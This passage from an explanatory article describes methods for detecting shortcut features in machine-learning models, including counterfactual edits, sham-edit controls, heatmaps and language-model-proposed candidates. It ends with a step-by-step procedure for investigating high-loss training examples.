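Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, suggest telling these cases apart by comparing a feature's effect on the prediction with its effect on the label. Suppose, with invented figures, that people relabelled the edited comments, and that removing the insults lowered the share they called toxic by 60 percentage points, while removing the religious words lowered it by 2. The classifier's reaction to insults would then be mostly justified, but its reaction to religious words would not.

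Kumar and colleagues prove that a feature's effect on the label can be determined if someone can edit the feature and the label depends only on the input, as it does when annotators see only the text. If something outside the input also affects the label, the effect may be impossible to determine. For instance, if a doctor based a diagnosis partly on a blood test, relabelling an edited X-ray wouldn't reproduce the diagnosis.

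Another option is to test the model only where the cue should make no difference. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether a person from a given demographic group would believe a claim. Some predictions changed when they swapped the group, say from rural to urban. Because such changes may reflect real differences between groups, they also selected claims on which the groups had given the same distribution of answers, and took changed predictions on these claims as signs of a shortcut. Llama and DeepSeek models generally changed their predictions much more often than Mistral and Qwen models.

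### Edits that change too much

Changing a feature isolates its effect only if nothing else changes. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that puts a small magenta patch in the corner of every image from certain classes, then covers it with a black square at test time. If accuracy fell, the cause could be the missing patch or the black square, which is also new to the network. Covering the same corner in images from classes that never had the patch would show how much the square alone affects accuracy.

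*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) avoids this problem by moving the shortcut to the other class instead of hiding it. In training, some images of one class had a short red line in the corner, and some images of the other had a blue one. One test set swapped the lines between the classes. The network had already seen both lines, so only their pairing with the classes was new.

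For features that are harder to move, a sham edit can serve as a control. Before moving a bird from a lake to a forest, a researcher can move it to a different lake. Any change in loss from this sham edit must come from the pasting, the new lighting or the particular lake. Subtracting this change from the lake-to-forest change gives a better estimate of the shortcut effect than the lake-to-forest change alone.

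### Finding a feature to switch

All of these tests need a candidate feature. Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, can suggest one. Delzer and Bender's heatmaps clearly showed the smile network responding to the watermark. But a heatmap only shows which part of an image a network responds to, not which property of that part. It can't easily show whether the network is using a tissue sample's colour or its texture, because both cover the same pixels. Heatmaps may also look reassuring for images that don't contain the shortcut.

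Clustering many heatmaps partly solves the second problem, since one cluster may contain the images that a network classifies by a shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried this with a method called SpRAy, which failed to produce usable group labels for four of their nine dataset versions, including both versions in which gender was the shortcut. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that a person who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated them.

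Researchers also commonly use attention to judge what a model uses, and it can mislead in a similar way. Gerigk and colleagues penalized robot models for attending to images. This raised a measure of how far instructions steered the models' internal features to above 90%, but π₀ still followed the camera angle in 68% of crossed episodes.

Counterfactual explanations can suggest a shortcut without anyone having to guess it first. A generator makes small, realistic changes to an image until the network changes its prediction, and a person looks at what is different. If the prediction changes to "smiling" and the mouth has moved, that suggests the network is using the mouth, as it should. If only the watermark has become darker, the watermark is a good candidate for a shortcut. The generator has to keep the image realistic because networks often change their predictions in response to faint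 noise that a person can't interpret.

UNMASK uses a language model to propose candidate shortcuts, which finds more than searching for single words. On CivilComments, the ten words most associated with toxicity were all insults, whereas UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight annotated identities, even though it had no identity labels. It missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava point out that it also can't find shortcuts, such as topic or style, that don't fit a simple expression.

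### An order of tests for a list of high-loss examples

Someone who has only a list of high-loss examples can begin with the cheap tests, which need no idea of what the shortcut might be:

1. Check the labels. Have people label the listed examples and an equally large random sample from the same classes, without seeing the recorded labels or the model's predictions. Recalculate the losses with the corrected labels, and drop examples whose loss is no longer high.
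2. Rule out memorization and chance. Split the training data into five parts and measure each example's loss with a model that trained on the other four. Repeat this with other random seeds, and keep the examples that have a high loss nearly every time.
3. Rule out underfitting. Train these models for longer, or use larger ones, and see whether the loss on the left-out examples falls.
4. Account for rare and hard classes. Compare each class's share of the list with its share of the data, and from here on compare listed examples only with others of the same class.
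5. Look for a candidate feature. Note which wrong label the model gives each listed example, and look for something it shares with ordinary examples of that label. Language-model proposals, heatmaps and counterfactual explanations can add ideas.
6. Switch the candidate feature on new examples, both easy and hard, with a sham edit as a control. If there are three or more labels, count how many of the errors follow the feature.
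7. If the feature has an effect, check whether it should. Have people relabel some of the edited examples, or decide from knowledge of the task whether the feature will remain reliable.
8. If retraining is affordable, train one model on data in which the feature is uninformative and another on an equally large sample that keeps the correlation. Use the same class sizes for both.

Steps 5 and 6 should include low-loss examples, because a shortcut that works for the whole training set adds no examples to the list. If no candidate feature has an effect and people also struggle to classify the listed examples, intrinsic difficulty is the most likely explanation. If people find them easy, the cause is probably a feature that nobody has tested yet.
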